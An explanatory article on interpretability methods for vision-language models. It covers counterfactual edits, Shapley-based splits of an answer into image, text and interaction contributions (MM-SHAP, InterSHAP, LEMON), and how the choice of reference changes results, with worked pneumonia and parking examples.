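# Counterfactual and compositional explanations of how multimodal models combine images and text

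## What these explanations show and the ideas they use

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text and returns a label, a score or more text. Its answer can depend on the image alone, the text alone, each separately, or something that only the two together convey, and which of these it depends on is not clear from the answer alone. Counterfactual and compositional explanations are two ways to find out. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. A compositional explanation breaks a decision into parts and describes how they combine.

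*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a model that reads a chest X-ray and the patient's clinical notes and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. Standard explanation methods handle one modality (one kind of input, here image or text) at a time, so they produce a heatmap, which is a coloured overlay on the hazy parts of the lungs, and separately highlight words in the notes, such as "cough". Both displays look reasonable because doctors associate lung haziness and coughing with pneumonia. But a model that ignored the X-ray and answered from the word "cough" could produce the same two displays as a model that combined the X-ray with the notes. The word often appears alongside pneumonia labels in training data, and it is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not valid evidence for it. A doctor who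 saw the heatmap might wrongly believe that the model had confirmed the diagnosis on the X-ray.

Real models also behave as in Agarwal's illustration. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept each question fixed and swapped in other patients' X-rays. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered Yes to every question whatever the image. It was still right on 59.7% of the questions about whether a finding was present, because Yes was the correct answer to most of them. Four of the eight systems did respond to what the image showed, but accuracy alone would not have distinguished them from the rest.

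### From image and text to one answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The encoder typically cuts the image into small patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). The language model also turns pieces of text, called tokens, into vectors. In Google's Gemma 3, each image becomes 256 "visual tokens" that go into the prompt with the text (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*).

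The vectors then pass through many layers of attention, an operation in which each position takes in information from other positions. In Gemma 3, image positions take in information from one another but not from a question that comes after the image, while the question's positions can take in information from the image. After a few layers, the vector at a word in the question may carry information from the picture, so counting text tokens and image tokens no longer shows how much each modality contributed. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift toward training models on images and text together from the start, instead of adding vision to a finished language model. Many newer models are trained this way, but this does not make the two contributions any easier to separate.

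The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. An explanation tries to account for a number computed from these probabilities, called the class score. This is usually the log-odds of the model's answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. A "Yes" with probability 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2, and one with probability 0.5 has log-odds of 0. The class score can change a good deal before the answer changes.

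### Counterfactual and compositional explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation. Its example is a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. In general, a system gave score p because certain variables had values v, and it would have given score p′ if those variables had had values v′ and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which Wachter and colleagues call the "closest possible world". They add that several different changes may help a person more than the single smallest one.

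A counterfactual ties the decision to facts outside the system, so people can make or check it without understanding the system's millions of internal variables. It describes only the system, not the world, so it can be correct even when the model has a bad reason for its answer. This makes counterfactuals useful for finding shortcuts. For example, deleting "cough" from the notes while leaving the X-ray unchanged might change the pneumonia model's answer to "no pneumonia". A change in the answer after an edit is called a flip.

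Suppose a driver sends a model a photo of a street sign that bans parking on Sundays, with the message "It is Sunday. May I park here?" The answer is no, because the sign bans Sunday parking and today is Sunday. A compositional explanation of this answer gives two pieces of evidence, one from the photo and one from the message, and the rule that joins them. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) used such logical rules to describe single units inside a network. A unit might respond to "((Cat OR Car) AND White)", an example from *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025).

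How a model combines its components matters as much as what each component computes. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) describes a medical model in which one component computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. Even a full account of both components doesn't show whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks, which would give different predictions. Counterfactuals can also test a compositional explanation. If the parking explanation is right, changing "Sunday" to "Monday" in the message should flip the answer, and so should replacing the photo with one of a sign that bans parking on a different day.

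Text serves here as both evidence and explanation, which are easy to confuse. The driver's message and the patient's notes are evidence that the model takes as input before it answers, so editing the notes and running the model again can change the diagnosis. A sentence such as "the model answered no because of the sign" is an explanation, and rewording it afterwards doesn't change the decision. Reasoning that a model generates before its answer falls between the two, because the model also takes its own earlier words as input.

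### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation seems to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). They argue that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to the model's reasoning.

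Something close to this has happened with medical images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with. It also wrote explanations of the images that were sometimes indistinguishable from human-written ones, even though it could not have based them on the images.

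Heatmaps have a further weakness with two modalities. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that reading a heatmap as faithful assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently. The parking question violates this assumption, since the sign matters only because of the day in the message.

They do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful and propose judging faithfulness by degree instead. Even the degree is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary across tasks and models. An explanation is decision-relevant if changing the evidence it cites changes the model's output in the way the explanation implies. This property is narrower than faithfulness, and anyone who can run the model can check it. The same check works on reasons that a model gives for its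 own answer. It does not show how the model computed the answer internally.

Early work on explanations that combine pictures and words tested both plausibility and decision relevance. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected human-written reasons for answers to questions about pictures and for labels of activities in photos, then trained a model to answer, point to a region of the image and write a justification. Human judges rated 45.1% of its justifications for the picture questions as equal to or better than the human ones, against 40.1% for a version that did not point to a region. This comparison with human reasons measures plausibility. Kanehira, Takemoto and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos*, explained why a classifier had put a video in one class and not another. For example, they explained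 the choice of pole vault over long jump with the attribute "using pole" and a box that follows the pole through the video. The classifier received only video, so the words served only to explain its decision. Kanehira and colleagues also tested the regions on the classifier itself. On a set of sports videos, masking the chosen region lowered the probability of the predicted class in 89% of cases, against 76% for masking the centre of the frame. This is evidence of decision relevance, but the test did not establish that masking the region would change the classification from pole vault to long jump.

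### Necessary and sufficient evidence

Evidence is necessary if the model no longer gives the same answer without it. It is sufficient if the model gives the same answer when everything else is gone. Suppose an X-ray shows a hazy patch and the notes mention the patch too. Three imaginary models all answer "pneumonia":

| Evidence available | Either source is enough | Both sources required | Only the notes count |
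|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray and notes | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| X-ray only | pneumonia | no pneumonia | no pneumonia |
| Notes only | pneumonia | no pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Neither | no pneumonia | no pneumonia | no pneumonia |

When either source alone is enough, the X-ray is sufficient but not necessary, because the notes carry the same information. This is called redundancy. When the model needs both sources, as with the parking sign, each is necessary but not sufficient. Information available only from the two together is called synergy.

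If one model can answer from either the X-ray or the notes, and another reads only the notes, removing the X-ray changes neither model's answer. This removal therefore cannot distinguish a model that could have used the image from one that ignores it. Running each model on the X-ray alone can.

### Agarwal's three requirements

In a position paper, Agarwal proposes three requirements for an explanation of a multimodal model. The paper supports them with illustrative cases but does not test whether any existing method meets them. The formulas below cover the image, and the same ones apply to the text. I is the image, T is the text, f(I, T) is the model's output, and E(I, T) is the explanation of the image's role in that output, such as a heatmap. I₀ is a reference, a neutral substitute for the image such as a blank one.

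**Modality influence.** If replacing the image changes the output a lot, the explanation of the image must change a lot too:

Δf = |f(I, T) − f(I₀, T)|

ΔE = ‖E(I, T) − E(I₀, T)‖

ΔE ≥ αΔf − β, where α > 0 and β ≥ 0

Agarwal calls this "Granger-style" influence, after the economist Clive Granger's test of whether one data series helps to predict another. The paper's abstract describes it as how removing one modality affects the explanation of *another*, but the formula compares the explanation of the same modality before and after the removal.

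A bigger gap is that the formula sets a minimum for ΔE but no maximum. If the pneumonia model ignores the X-ray, Δf is zero, the right-hand side is −β, and every heatmap passes, including the misleading one. Agarwal says ΔE should be close to zero in that case, but the inequality does not require it.

The result of a removal test also depends on the reference that replaces the image. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with noise or a photo of a cat, the multimodal models that used images sometimes didn't answer questions about whether a finding was present, but when they did, they always answered No. A removal test with those references would make the image look necessary for every Yes and unnecessary for every No, regardless of what the X-ray had contributed.

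**Synergistic faithfulness.** Keeping only the highlighted parts of the image should leave the output almost the same, and removing only those parts should change it substantially. With Iₖ for the image that keeps only the highlighted parts and Iᵣ for the image without them:

|f(I, T) − f(Iₖ, T)| ≤ a

|f(I, T) − f(Iᵣ, T)| ≥ b

Agarwal requires explanations to pass both tests for every modality, which is impossible when the evidence is redundant. In the model for which either source is enough, deleting the hazy patch changes nothing while the notes still mention it, so even a perfectly accurate highlight fails the second test. If a model reads only the notes, no edit to the X-ray can change its output, so no explanation of that model can pass, even one that correctly marks the X-ray as unused. It makes more sense to compare the result of each edit with what the explanation claims. For example,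 the claim that either source is enough implies that removing one won't change the answer but removing both will.

The first test is also weaker than sufficiency as defined above, because it keeps the whole text while removing the other parts of the image. Both tests edit one modality at a time, so they do not measure synergy, despite the name. Measuring synergy also requires running the model with both modalities replaced, to separate the joint effect from the two individual ones.

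**Unified stability.** Small changes to the input should cause only small changes in the explanation. With I′ for an image that means the same as I, η for a tiny change to the image, and G for the explanation of the text's part:

‖E(I, T) − E(I′, T)‖ ≤ L‖I − I′‖

‖G(I + η, T) − G(I, T)‖ ≤ L′‖η‖

The constants L and L′ limit how fast the explanation may change relative to the input. The first line concerns the explanation of the edited modality, and the second concerns the explanation of the other one. In Agarwal's example, a slight change to a photo of a white dog beside a bicycle left the model's caption the same, but an explanation that ranked concepts by importance put "memes" above "puppy" and "labrador".

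That is a good reason to distrust the ranking, but stability can conflict with faithfulness. If a tiny edit switches a model from relying on the image to relying on the text, an accurate explanation has to change sharply too. A heatmap that was identical for every input would meet both limits without explaining how the model used any of them.

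## Splitting one decision into image, text and joint contributions

For models that choose among fixed answers, *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer's score into an image part, a text part and a joint part by running the model with the image replaced, with the text replaced and with both replaced. The calculation needs only the answer's score, so it also works on commercial models that return answer probabilities.

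### Four scores from one answer

The model reads a chest X-ray and clinical notes and answers "pneumonia". Each run with altered inputs gives a new score for "pneumonia", even if the model would now answer something else. Subtracting one score from another is meaningful only if both are for the same answer.

The class score, written v(I, T) for image I and text T, is again the log-odds of the fixed answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives that answer. On a yes/no question, a score above zero means that the model still gives the answer. With more options, the most probable answer can have a negative score, because the score compares it with all the other options combined. For example, an answer at 40% against two others at 30% each has log-odds of about −0.4. For multiple-choice questions, Hasić and colleagues take p from the probabilities that a language model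 assigns to the options as the first token of its reply.

The next choice is a reference, the image I₀ and text T₀ that stand in for the originals. Suppose that I₀ is an X-ray of clear lungs and T₀ is a set of notes with no respiratory symptoms. The model scores the four combinations:

- both original: v(I, T) = 3.0
- image only: v(I, T₀) = 0.5
- text only: v(I₀, T) = −1.0
- neither: v(I₀, T₀) = −2.0

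"Image only" is shorthand, because the model still receives the reference notes in that run. All four runs must use the same reference, because otherwise the differences between them would partly reflect a change of reference.

The two main effects compare each modality alone with neither, and the interaction is whatever they leave unexplained:

image effect = v(I, T₀) − v(I₀, T₀) = 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5

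text effect = v(I₀, T) − v(I₀, T₀) = −1.0 + 2.0 = 1.0

interaction = v(I, T) − v(I, T₀) − v(I₀, T) + v(I₀, T₀) = 3.0 − 0.5 + 1.0 − 2.0 = 1.5

The three contributions add up to 5.0, the whole change from −2.0 to 3.0. They are the two-input case of the Shapley–Taylor index, which *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines for any number of inputs.

Restoring the original X-ray raises the score by 2.5 with the reference notes and by 4.0, from −1.0 to 3.0, with the original notes. The difference of 1.5 is the interaction. It is the same for the notes, which raise the score by 1.0 with the reference X-ray and by 2.5 with the original X-ray.

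Ordinary Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among players, hide this interaction. The method restores the inputs in every possible order, credits each input with the change in score when it is restored, and averages the credits. The X-ray gets (2.5 + 4.0) / 2 = 3.25 and the notes get (1.0 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.75. These also add up to 5.0, but each includes half of the interaction. A model that scored the X-ray and the notes separately and added the results could produce the same two values.

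The older Shapley interaction index gives the pair its own number but leaves the Shapley values unchanged, so the terms here add up to 3.25 + 1.75 + 1.5 = 6.5, which is more than the change in the score. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed their index so that the terms always add up to the change. With three or more inputs, a version with no terms for groups larger than pairs also includes any three-way effect in the pair terms.

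The four scores also show which evidence was necessary or sufficient relative to this reference. For a yes/no decision with a threshold of zero, the X-ray is sufficient because it gives a score of 0.5 on its own, and necessary because the score without it is −1.0. The notes are neither sufficient nor necessary. A main effect measures a modality's effect on its own, so it is closer to sufficiency. Adding the interaction to the main effect gives the amount the score falls when only that modality is removed, which is closer to necessity.

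### When the interaction vanishes or turns negative

The next table repeats the calculation with a blank image and empty notes as the reference. It then shows a different model and patient, where the X-ray and the notes contain the same evidence.

| | Clear X-ray, symptom-free notes | Blank image, empty notes | Redundant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both original | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Image only | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
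| Text only | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Neither | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Image effect** | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| **Text effect** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| **Interaction** | 1.5 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Shapley value, image | 3.25 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value, text | 1.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

With the blank reference, the interaction disappears, although the model, the patient and the answer are the same. Both results are valid, but they are comparisons with different references, so the claim that "the model combined the X-ray and the notes" is incomplete without the reference.

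When the image and text provide redundant evidence, either one alone raises the score to 3.0, and adding the other changes nothing. Adding the two main effects counts the same evidence twice, and the interaction of −3.0 corrects for this. Removing only the image or only the text leaves the score at 3.0. The Shapley values are 1.5 each, which wrongly suggests that the image and text make modest, separate contributions.

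A negative interaction can come from redundancy or from conflict between the image and text. The interaction can also be zero even if the model does not treat them separately, because synergy in one part of the evidence can cancel redundancy in another. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (Wen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar equation for information in a dataset, in which a single measure of the link between two modalities and the answer equals redundancy minus synergy.

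The choice of class score can create an interaction too. In the blank-reference example, the log-odds add up perfectly. When the same four scores from the same model are converted to probabilities, they are about 0.95, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and the interaction becomes −0.16. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, the second source raises them less when the first has already raised them. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) avoided a similar problem in survival models by using the logarithm of the risk, because risks that multiply would have looked like interactions the model had learned.

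### What percentages leave out

Many methods turn contributions into percentages by dropping the signs and dividing by the total:

share = 100 × |contribution| / (|image effect| + |text effect| + |interaction|)

With the clear X-ray and symptom-free notes as the reference, the shares are 50% image, 20% text and 30% interaction. In the redundant example, each share is a third, but each would also be a third if the four scores were 9, 3, 3 and 0, where the interaction is +3. The shares are the same even though the second source adds nothing in the redundant example and adds twice as much as it would alone in the other.

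The signs of the main effects matter too. If the image effect in the 50-20-30 example were −2.5 instead of 2.5, the X-ray alone would count against pneumonia and the three contributions would sum to zero, but the shares would still be 50%, 20% and 30%. The shares would also stay the same if every contribution were a hundred times smaller. If a patient's notes were identical to the reference notes, the text effect and the interaction would both be zero, so the X-ray would get 100% even if it barely changed the score.

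Hasić and colleagues therefore use shares only for display and keep the signed values for analysis. They tried the calculation with the commercial model Qwen3.8 Omni Flash on 47 dermatology cases, each with a photo, a description and five possible answers. Among cases with the shortest descriptions, the average shares were 41.8% image, 29.8% text and 28.4% interaction. Among those with the longest, they were 16.1%, 52.7% and 31.2%. The interaction share is too large to ignore, but these averages do not show whether the descriptions complemented the photos or repeated them.

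### Choosing the reference

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sum up the choice of reference as "Compared to what?" They argue that no method of dividing credit among inputs is free of assumptions, so people should report the assumptions along with the result. Four kinds of reference are common for images and text:

| Reference | Question it answers | Main risk |
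|---|---|---|
| Blank or masked input | What does this input add to having none? | The model may treat the blank as evidence |
| Noise | What does it add to meaningless input? | The model may never have met anything like it |
| Another example's input | What does it add to an ordinary case? | The image and text may contradict each other |
| Counterfactual edit | Which changes separate it from a similar case with a different answer? | The result depends on which edit the search found |

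*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compares several kinds of blank input as substitutes for a missing image: all-black and all-white images, vectors of zeros, and repeated whitespace tokens. Another option is to block the model's attention to the removed tokens, so they need no replacement.

Unnatural inputs, such as the noise and cat photos that Lotfinia and colleagues used, mislead because the score then reflects both the missing information and the model's reaction to something strange. Swift and colleagues measured this effect in a model that predicts brain tumour survival from microscope images and gene activity. Interaction made up 3.03% of the total when they replaced a missing input with the dataset average, 3.51% when they used another patient's data, and 12.13% when they used zeros. They attribute the jump to inputs unlike any real data. Testing only with zeros could therefore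 have made the model appear to combine its inputs four times as much.

However, zeros are not always the worst choice. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) compares four ways of removing the image from LLaVA-1.5, as part of a method for reducing false statements about pictures. With zeros, the method scored 3.55 overall on a hallucination benchmark, compared with 3.48 for a vector trained to represent "no image", 3.22 for shuffled image tokens and 3.15 for noise. Shuffling did worse than zeros even though it keeps realistic values. But the benchmark measured how well the method reduced false statements, not how accurately it measured the image's contribution.

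In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) propose testing references before using them. Their models read documents as text, layout and image, and each modality needs its own reference. They list candidates for each modality and try every combination, replacing a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the input and measuring the model's performance over three repetitions. This shows how much performance drops with each reference, but it can't fully separate the damage done by the reference itself from the loss of useful information, which should lower performance too.

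Another patient's X-ray is at least a real X-ray, and averaging over many patients makes the result depend less on any one of them. Sarpong and Commey also describe a version that draws replacements to fit the remaining evidence. Given a hazy X-ray, for example, it would mostly draw notes that mention a cough. This keeps the pairs realistic but is a poor way to find out which modality a model used. If a model uses only the notes, a hazy X-ray would still raise the score by bringing in notes that mention a cough, so the X-ray would get credit even though the model did not use it.

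Counterfactual references suit a person who wants to know why the model gave one answer rather than another, since they compare the input with a similar one that got a different answer. Hasić and colleagues generate them by searching for edits to the image and text, and average over several references when the search finds more than one. But the search may change only the image or only the text. If it changed only the notes, I₀ would be the same as I, and the image effect and interaction would be exactly zero even if the model relied heavily on the X-ray. The mixed runs can pair an image and notes that contradict each other, such as clear lungs with notes that describe a hazy patch. The search is also slow, at 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor (GPU).

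Trying another ready-made reference takes much less work. The score with both originals stays the same, so each new reference needs only three more runs. If the interaction changes sign between two reasonable references, anyone claiming that the model combined the inputs should state which comparison they mean.

### MM-SHAP and the contributions of words and patches

The four-score calculation treats the image and the text as one piece each. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) instead treats each text token and each image patch as a separate player, computes its Shapley value, and adds up the values within each modality.

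The model first scores the original pair, for example with the probability that a caption matches a photo. MM-SHAP cuts the photo into patches, usually 16, aiming for about as many patches as text tokens. It then hides random subsets of the pieces, replacing hidden words with a mask token and setting the pixels of hidden patches to zero. The change in score when a piece joins a subset, averaged over subsets with suitable weights, gives its Shapley value φ. The last step drops the signs:

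text share = (sum of |φ| over text tokens) / (sum of |φ| over all tokens and patches)

The image's share is whatever remains after the text's share. With 40 pieces, an exact calculation would need about a trillion subsets. Parcalabescu and Frank instead sample 2p + 1 subsets for p pieces, or 81 in this case. On an NVIDIA Titan X, this took 2 seconds per image and caption for ALBEF, 3 for CLIP and 15 for LXMERT. To show individual examples, they sampled ten times as many subsets, because sampling errors average out over a dataset but not within one decision.

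MM-SHAP has no interaction term, so it divides any joint effect of a word and a patch between them, just as 1.5 was divided between the X-ray and the notes. It also takes the absolute value of each piece's contribution, which makes the shares differ from those of whole modalities. If one patch adds 1 to the score and another subtracts 1, the image's net contribution is 0, but MM-SHAP counts 2 towards its share. Cutting a modality into more pieces can also raise its share, because every sampling error adds a positive amount.

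The original results are now mainly of historical interest. Parcalabescu and Frank found that whether a vision-language model relied more on text or on images depended on both the model and the input. At the time, some researchers thought these models relied mostly on text, and others thought they relied mostly on images. For photos with matching captions, the average text share was 35.5% for LXMERT, 50.3% for CLIP and between 56.6% and 64.1% for four versions of ALBEF. When Parcalabescu and Frank swapped in captions from other photos, LXMERT's text share rose to 62.8%.

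MM-SHAP is intended not to depend on a model's accuracy. After further training on question answering, one version of ALBEF accepted almost every matching caption and every mismatched one, so it couldn't tell them apart. Its text share on matching captions was 64.1%. MM-SHAP can therefore measure how much a failing model relies on each modality, but a high share doesn't mean that the modality helped.

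Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, object to the unsigned shares and to how much computation sampling takes when an image in a current model can take up more than a thousand tokens. Their method keeps the signs and blocks attention to the removed tokens. It also uses a different score, which measures how close the model's answer probabilities are to those it gives from the text alone. A positive value means a piece pulls the model towards the answer it would give without the image. To save time, they train a small network to predict the Shapley values from the model's internal states. This was 187 times faster than KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, and needs only two runs of the large model per decision. The speedup comes after an initial round of sampling and training, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

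### InterSHAP and the share of interaction

*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) returns to whole modalities and measures what share of a model's behaviour comes from combining them. Its method, InterSHAP, runs the model with every combination of modalities present or masked, so two modalities need four runs. It then computes the ordinary Shapley values and the interaction between modalities, and subtracts the interaction from the Shapley values so that it isn't counted twice.

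For the pneumonia example, it would start from 3.25 and 1.75. It stores the interaction as two halves of 0.75, one for each modality, and subtracting them leaves the main effects of 2.5 and 1.0. The result is:

InterSHAP = (0.75 + 0.75) / (2.5 + 1.0 + 0.75 + 0.75) = 30%

With two modalities, InterSHAP uses the same three contributions as the Shapley–Taylor calculation and gives the interaction's unsigned share. *MultiSHAP* (2025), a related method, applies the same difference of four scores to pairs of one image patch and one word.

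InterSHAP's local score is the interaction's share of one decision. Its global score averages each signed contribution over the dataset before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects cancel. If the interaction is 1.5 for one patient and −1.5 for another, the global score for the two is zero, although both decisions involved an interaction. Questions about a single patient therefore require the local score.

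Wenderoth and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a known structure. In one dataset, each modality carried one hidden bit and the correct answer was yes when exactly one of the two bits was 1, so neither modality was useful alone. In another, one modality contained all the information. The global scores for the rules themselves were 99.7% on the first dataset and 0% on the second. Neural networks trained on these datasets scored 98.0% and 0.2%. The local scores for the rules were less exact, at 96.9% and 1.8%, which the researchers attribute to masking errors that average out over many examples.

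Other results are harder to interpret. A network trained on redundant data scored 38.6%, and one trained on data with no useful information scored 57.8%. A high score therefore does not show that combining the modalities helped, or that the model found information in the pair that neither modality contains alone. *MSCR* (2026) presents a training method meant to bring out synergy and reports higher global InterSHAP scores for its models in three settings, but more redundancy could also raise the score.

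On medical data, Wenderoth and colleagues found little interaction. It made up 0.4% to 1.9% of behaviour in networks that classified cells from RNA and protein measurements, and 1.2% to 12.3% in models that predicted diagnoses or deaths from hospital records. These models did not read images and text, so the figures are weak evidence about vision-language models. The cell data still give a reason to examine single decisions, because predictions for the two rarest cell types depended largely on interactions, which the average over all cells hid. The scores were computed from probabilities, which can produce an interaction even when the contributions to the log-odds simply add up, as in the blank-reference example.

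The computation required grows exponentially with the number of modalities but not with the number of words or pixels. Swift and colleagues needed 2,300 runs for 575 patients, which took about three minutes on an ordinary graphics card. Results with more than two modalities are less certain. In the artificial data that required every modality, the score fell from 98.0% with two to 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues think that the data and the network's weaker performance explain the drop, but they could not rule out a fault in InterSHAP.

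Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when they share a name. Swift and colleagues' published formula leaves half of the interaction inside each modality's contribution and counts only half of it as interaction. For the pneumonia example, it gives 0.75 / 5.75, or 13%, instead of 30%. Their comparison of references is still informative because they used one model and one procedure throughout.

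### LEMON and a simple model fitted around one decision

*LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) changes the input many times and fits a simple formula to predict how the score will respond, rather than using Shapley values. It divides the image into regions and the text into words or tokens, and gives each piece a switch z that is 1 when the piece is present and 0 when a reference replaces it. In their tests on questions about pictures, the researchers used 800 random combinations of these switches. Combinations that change less of the original input get more weight. LEMON measures the change separately for each modality so that an image with many regions does not outweigh a short question.

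The formula is a weighted sum with one coefficient β for each piece:

predicted score = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₖzₖ

The fit minimises the weighted squared error plus two penalties. One penalises the size of each modality's coefficients as a group, so it can remove the whole image or the whole text. The other penalises each coefficient separately and removes individual regions or words. Together they leave a short list of evidence. The importance of a region or word is the absolute value of its coefficient, |β|, and the importance of a modality is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. Both measures are unsigned, but the coefficients have signs, which can be used to colour a heatmap.

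A sum like this has no term for the image and text together. In the pneumonia example, we can use one switch for the X-ray and one for the notes. With equal weights and no penalties, the best fit to the four scores has coefficients of 3.25 for the X-ray and 1.75 for the notes. These are the ordinary Shapley values, with half the interaction in each. The formula is off by about 0.4 on each score, and this error is the only sign of the interaction. LEMON's real weights and penalties would change the numbers but not add a term for the interaction.

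LEMON's main advantage is speed. For CLIP, an explanation took 7.5 seconds on average, against 9.8 for MM-SHAP and 61.3 for DIME, an older method that does separate out interactions. For LXMERT, the times were 20.6, 30.7 and 42.6 seconds. Qin and colleagues also report that LEMON needed 35 times fewer model runs than MM-SHAP for CLIP, but their counts are hard to reconcile with the methods. The reported averages are 2,714 runs for LEMON, which had a budget of 800, and 96,030 for MM-SHAP, whose creators needed about 81 for a typical caption. The times are probably a better guide to how much computation each method needs in practice.

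The explanations also vary from run to run because each run draws new random combinations. The rank correlation between repeated runs, which would be 1 if the order of importance never changed, was 0.68 for CLIP and 0.60 for LXMERT. MM-SHAP was somewhat steadier, at 0.72 and 0.69. Qin and colleagues suggest using more combinations and taking the median over several runs, but this would use up some of the time saved.

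They also applied LEMON to a model that reads a chest X-ray, a short clinical text and vital signs. Over 24 predictions, the image accounted for an average of 68% of the fitted coefficients, the text for 26% and the vital signs for 6%. For the five predictions of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the image share was 83%. The highlighted regions often overlapped with areas that radiologists had marked, which makes the explanations more plausible but does not show that the model used those areas. The shares also have no interaction term, so a prediction that required both the X-ray and the text could have the same shares as one that added separate evidence from each.

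## Editing the image and text until the decision changes

Shares and coefficients measure how much an X-ray and a set of notes raised the score for "pneumonia". They don't show what would have to be different for the model to give another answer, so researchers edit the input until the answer changes.

### What to change and what to aim for

An edit can change the image, the text or both, and it can remove, replace or add something. For example, it might erase the hazy patch from the X-ray, replace "cough" with "headache" in the notes, or add a sentence saying the patient has heart failure. Removal can only test the effect of evidence that is already present. If a model answers "pneumonia" partly because the notes mention no other cause of a cough, only adding another cause will reveal that.

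The search must also either accept any new answer or aim for a particular one. For a yes/no question these are the same, but with more options they can give different explanations. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives the example of a question about where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use. The answer is "the drawer". Deleting "not" changes it to "on the bed", and changing "clean" to "dirty" changes it to "in the laundry hamper". Each edit explains why the answer was "the drawer" rather than a different alternative. A search that accepts any new answer returns whichever edit is easier to find. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) lets the user name the target class for an image.

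Other edits change the correct answer to test whether the model's answer changes with it. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) uses an image editor to change one object or attribute so that a wrong option in a multiple-choice question becomes correct. The editor succeeded on 4,396 of 5,079 attempts. *VisualFLIP* (2026) makes similar edits and rejects a case if no small edit gives a definite new answer.

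These edits can expose a model that barely uses the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) edited pictures to change the number of things they showed, such as an animal's legs. A small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the original pictures, but gave the same answer for 131 of them after the edit. A search that continues until the model's answer changes could miss this problem, because it might end with a drastic edit that changed the answer or find no such edit.

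### Validity, proximity and sparsity

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual search as a minimisation:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0 and x′ ∈ M

Here x is the original input, x′ is the edited one, and d is the distance between them. The score f is positive when the model gives the original answer, so f(x′) < 0 means the edit changed the answer. M is the set of realistic inputs.

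An edit is valid if it changes the answer or, when a target answer has been chosen, changes it to that target. The flip rate is the percentage of cases in which a method produces a valid edit. Proximity means the edited input is close to the original overall, and sparsity means only a few things changed.

Proximity and sparsity can conflict. Bender and colleagues imagine a photo of a face that a classifier only narrowly labels as smiling rather than serious. The closest image that flips the label might have faint changes to unrelated pixels, while an image with a visible change to the mouth alone would be further from the original. They prefer the change to the mouth because a person can understand it.

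Validity and proximity compete too. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE, which comes in two versions. One penalises the absolute size of each pixel change and the other penalises its square. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, report results for both on pairs of animals, with a similarity score that would be 1 for identical images:

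| Animals | Flip rate, absolute | Similarity, absolute | Flip rate, squared | Similarity, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorrel horse and zebra | 47% | 0.92 | 81% | 0.90 |
| Persian and Egyptian cat | 85% | 0.85 | 97% | 0.78 |
| Cougar and cheetah | 77% | 0.91 | 95% | 0.88 |

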